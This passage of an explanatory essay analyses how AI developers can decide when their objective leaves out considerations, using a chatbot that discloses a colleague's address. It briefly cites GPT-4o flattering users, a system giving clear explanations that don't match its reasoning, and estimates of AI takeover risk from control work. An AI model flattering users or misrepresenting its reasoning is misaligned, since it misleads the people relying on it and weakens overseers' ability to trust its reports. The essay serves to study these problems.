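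Exploration of this kind can find missing options, but the agent still judges each new action by its reward, so it won't find considerations that the reward leaves out. Suppose the chatbot finds that it can offer to forward a message to the colleague, and raters give this reply 6 for helpfulness. The chatbot would reject this reply in favour of A, even though the reply protects the colleague's privacy.

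Open-ended human review comes closer to an "explore" action for considerations. In the earlier example of a review without a rubric, each reply had a 1% chance of revealing the address problem, as in the first row of the table. If all the reviewers share the developers' blind spot, that chance is zero for every reply.

### Reserving credence for the unknown

A Bayesian can try to handle unawareness with ordinary probabilities by reserving some for "something I haven't thought of", which philosophers call a catch-all hypothesis. People who take it seriously have reason to look for new hypotheses, keep their options open and expect their estimates to change. But to compare two options, they also need to know how likely the catch-all is and how good or bad each option would be if it were true.

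*Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* suggests basing the reserve on the evidence behind a model, namely how long someone has thought about the topic and how many successful predictions they have made. In its example, someone 200 years ago tries to guess the fastest-moving science of 2023. They could list every science they knew and still miss computer science, but they could reasonably suspect that their list was incomplete.

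Developers can also use the results of past searches to estimate how likely it is that they have missed a consideration. Suppose they think there is a 50% chance that they have missed something important about the chatbot's replies, and reviewers then read 300 replies and object to none. If each reply had a 1% chance of revealing a missing consideration, the probability that one exists falls to about 5%. But if these reviewers would be unable to notice half of the missing considerations, the probability falls only to 34%. Reading more replies can't bring it below 33%, so the developers would need different reviewers to get it any lower.

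The utility of the catch-all is harder to justify. *Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø, 2014) adds a consequence called "none of the above" to the authors' earlier model. Its example is a choice between an established drug and a new one that did better in tests but could have unforeseen side effects. Suppose success is worth 1 and failure 0. The established drug succeeds 70% of the time and otherwise fails. The new drug succeeds 80% of the time, fails 15% of the time, and has an unforeseen effect in the remaining 5%. If u is the utility of the unforeseen effect, the new drug has an expected utility of 0.8 + 0.05u, compared with 0.7 for the established drug, so the new drug is better if u is above −2.

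In this theory, u expresses a person's attitude to the unknown, which an observer can infer from the person's choices. It is low for a fearful person and high for an excited one. That is useful for describing behaviour, but it can't help developers decide whether fear is appropriate. Other theories include an assumption about how good or bad the unknown is. According to Karni and Vierø, Simon Grant and John Quiggin assume that a favourable surprise is better than every known consequence and an unfavourable one is worse.

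A discovery can also increase or decrease the reserve. Karni and Vierø point out that each newly explored region of the Earth left fewer regions to find, while the discovery of DNA's structure raised questions nobody had known to ask. Developers who discover the privacy problem could reasonably conclude either that fewer problems remain to be found or that they understand their chatbot less well than they thought.

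In the two-reply example, the reserve changes nothing if the unlisted consideration would affect both replies equally on average. A then keeps its lead of 1. With a reserve of 10%, B wins only if the developers expect the consideration to count against A by more than 10 points relative to B. Privacy actually counts against A by 5, so even developers who guessed this effect correctly would need a reserve above 20% for B to win.

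### What error bars can add

The developers could instead use their doubts to widen the error bars on their estimates. This makes no difference to someone who maximizes expected value and must accept or reject a single bet, because only the average matters. But error bars do matter when choosing among many options, because the highest estimate tends to be too high, as it does when a panel of judges picks the best of many replies.

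The remedy is to shrink each estimate towards the average, and to shrink imprecise estimates more. Suppose the true quality of replies averages 0 with a standard deviation of 1. A reply that scores 2 with an error of 1 has an expected quality of 1. A reply that scores 3 with an error of 3 has an expected quality of only 0.3, so the reply with the lower score is the better choice. A complete Bayesian calculation would already include this correction, but people and machines that can only approximate that calculation have to keep track of the errors separately.

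The correction works for noisy estimates, but it accounts for an unlisted consideration only if the error bars happen to be wider for the options that the consideration affects. In the two-reply example, the ratings of A and B are equally precise. If the developers widen every error bar equally to allow for the unknown, all the scores shrink by the same factor and A still comes first.

### Do the unknowns cancel out?

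In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues against assuming that unlisted considerations favour each option equally just because nobody knows which way they point. The essay is about people who try to choose whatever has the best total consequences for everyone, including in the distant future.

DiGiovanni represents a person's beliefs by a set of probability distributions over more specific versions of each hypothesis, including the catch-all. Much as with objective rationality, one strategy is better than another only if it is better under every distribution. If neither is better, the two are either exactly equal or incomparable. In the two-reply example, suppose the reserve is 20% and the unlisted consideration could shift the comparison by up to 10 points either way. A's lead could be anywhere from −1 to 3, so neither reply is better.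 If the shift could be at most 4 points, the lead would be between 0.2 and 1.8, and A would be better. The result depends on a range that the developers can't observe.

The essay applies this to work on AI control, which aims to keep AI systems from causing harm even if they have the wrong goals. DiGiovanni estimates that this work could reduce the probability of a permanent takeover by AI by 2 percentage points or raise it by 1, for example by making AI companies complacent. DiGiovanni acknowledges that these figures are "pulled out of thin air", because the evidence doesn't justify more precise ones.

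The essay also warns that the considerations people notice are a biased sample. People who like to act may think mostly of reasons to act, and members of a community tend to hear the same arguments. Developers face a similar problem if they recruit reviewers whose own addresses are online. Those reviewers will probably find privacy problems, but the developers will learn little about how common other problems are.

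DiGiovanni (2026), in *Cluelessness*, collects objections to the argument. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill see no fundamental difference between unawareness and ordinary uncertainty. In both cases, they argue, people lack information but can still weigh the possibilities. DiGiovanni responds that under ordinary uncertainty people can at least specify the outcomes they are weighing. MacAskill and Soares defend the view that the unknowns cancel out in expectation. DiGiovanni answers that each discovery should change people's beliefs about what else they have missed, which breaks the symmetry this view relies on.

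This answer is only partly convincing. Someone can treat the unknowns as balanced today and still expect to revise that view later. But people who have already made discoveries can't treat the unknowns as perfectly balanced. Developers who have just learned that some replies harm a third party have reason to suspect other harms to third parties, and A seems more likely than B to cause them. The reserve therefore counts against A, though the developers may not be able to say by how much.

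DiGiovanni doesn't extend the conclusion to everyday decisions, arguing that people can trust their judgment if they understand how their actions produce results and have succeeded in similar situations. Richard Ngo objects that people face the same kinds of ignorance in ordinary decisions without being clueless, so it's unclear why a larger scale should make such a difference. DiGiovanni's test is whether arbitrary choices about the missing details would change the comparison. They often won't when the choice is between two chatbot replies, but they may when it is about how to train a system for a billion people.

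### Acting without a complete list

Some precautions don't require anyone to name the missing consideration or give it a probability. They rely on other assumptions instead.

Developers can prefer steps they can reverse, such as a small trial before a full release. If 2% of replies give out an address, a trial with 1,000 requests exposes about 20 people, while a full release with a million requests exposes about 20,000. The trial only helps if someone notices the harm while it is running and the developers act on it. The users whom GPT-4o flattered could see its replies, but the colleague in the two-reply example never sees the conversation.

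Reversibility can also guide the choice of reply. A user who receives Reply B can come back and ask for the address, but nobody can take back an address once the user has it. This favors B without any reference to privacy. Reversibility can mislead, however, because waiting can have irreversible effects too. A chatbot that holds back information about the Pell Grant until it is more certain may cause a student to miss the application deadline.

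Engineers often use safety margins, such as building a bridge to carry several times the expected load. A margin covers unforeseen problems that act through the same quantity, such as a heavier lorry or weaker steel, but it may not cover problems that act in another way. The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapsed in 1940 in a wind of about 40 miles per hour. Its designers had allowed for the steady sideways force of much stronger winds, but not for the twisting motion that destroyed it. Similarly, requiring a higher helpfulness score gives the chatbot's developers a larger margin against unhelpful replies but none against disclosure.

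Robust decision making, which Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation developed for long-term policy, tests a plan against many simulated futures. Analysts look for the conditions under which the plan fails, revise the plan, and test it again. They don't need to agree on probabilities, and they may find harmful combinations of factors that nobody had considered together. But the simulation contains only the factors someone put into it, and the analysts need a criterion for failure. If the criterion is helpfulness, Reply A could pass in every simulated future. The method helps with an unlisted consideration mainly when affected people take part and propose their own criteria.

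Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield compare AI objectives with incomplete contracts. The parties to a contract can't foresee and describe every situation, but contracts still work because courts, customs and shared norms fill in what the parties left out. An employee told only to help customers would usually know not to hand out a colleague's home address. An AI system that optimizes a written objective lacks this background unless its designers provide it, so Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that AI systems need a way to draw on these outside norms.

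Of these four approaches, this is the only one that would favour Reply B because of privacy itself. The developers don't need to think of privacy if the surrounding society already has a norm about it. But the system has to predict how people would apply the norm and give that prediction enough weight against its stated objective. Dragan found that a language model's judgment of the same plan can depend on the wording of the question. Optimizing against a learned judge of norms would also make that judge a new proxy.

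Norms can also be missing or in conflict. Clinical experts may disagree about what makes a reply safe, and there may be no established custom for a new kind of AI behaviour. Norms can also leave out the same things the developers did. If most people never think about the Pell Grant, a chatbot that omits it breaks no rule that anyone would enforce. Human contracts also have the advantage that an injured party can go to court, while people outside a chatbot conversation often don't know they have anything to complain about.

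### Can any specification be complete?

Some authors argue that gaps are unavoidable. Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, claims that no system that optimizes a formal representation of human values can be robustly aligned by that means alone. Robust alignment here means that the system keeps the same values as it becomes more capable and meets new situations. The argument has three premises:

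1. Facts about what people choose can't by themselves establish what they ought to choose.
2. Human values are plural and often can't be ranked on a single scale, so no single utility function can represent them completely.
3. AI systems change the world in ways that alter the meaning of the concepts used to describe values.

Transparency illustrates the third premise. Developers may train a system to explain its reasoning clearly. If it later learns to give clear explanations that don't match its reasoning, "transparent" could mean either clear or faithful, a distinction nobody had needed before. More ratings won't settle which meaning to use if raters can't tell faithful explanations from unfaithful ones.

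Spizzirri argues that fixing one problem requires solving the others first. Learning values from data requires the data to converge, but plural values may not converge. Weighting those values requires moral grounds that data can't provide. Any solution also requires stable concepts. Spizzirri also argues that continual updating doesn't avoid these problems, because each update is another specification with the same faults.

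The first premise is too weak to support the argument. Children also learn morality from what people say and do, and Spizzirri cites their development as a model for an alternative in which values emerge through interaction. If children can become morally competent by learning from observed behaviour, the gap between facts and values doesn't by itself rule out machines doing the same. People can also supply moral premises directly, as the developers do when they decide that privacy matters.

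The second premise does not affect many decisions. For example, B is better than A for any weight on privacy above 0.2, so people who disagree widely about that weight can still agree on the reply. Spizzirri answers that a system must eventually choose among options with no agreed ranking, which requires an arbitrary weighting or human judgment. This is true of some choices, but an arbitrary choice between two acceptable options is not necessarily an alignment failure.

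The third premise is the most relevant to specification gaps because it explains how new ones can appear after release. It supports regular review and revision, but it doesn't show that every revision will come too late or omit something serious. Whether that happens depends on how fast the system changes the world and how quickly people notice.

Spizzirri means the argument to establish a ceiling on current methods, but concedes that they still have great practical value and that the proposed alternative also requires people to specify training environments and criteria for success. An incomplete objective can therefore be part of a safe system if something else limits the damage, as a quantilizer does when its base behaviour is safe enough.

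*What is Harm?* (Young, 2025) gives a more mathematical version. Let H(O) be the entropy of the true classification of harm, the amount of information needed to settle which outcomes are harmful. Let I(O; I) be how much of that information the system's specification contains. Young claims that I(O; I) is always smaller than H(O), because the truth about harm lies outside the specification and so contains information that the specification lacks.

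The last step doesn't follow. The result of a coin toss lies outside the notebook in which someone records it, but an accurate record contains the full 1 bit of information. Whether a specification of harm can be equally accurate depends on what harm is like, and the theorem assumes the answer. Young is more persuasive in observing that whether chemotherapy is harmful depends on the patient and the purpose of treatment, and that some harms become apparent only years later.

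It is still very plausible that any specification broad enough for a general-purpose chatbot will omit something. But this applies equally whether or not the objective includes privacy, so developers can't use it to tell which considerations are missing or whether a particular omission would change their decision.
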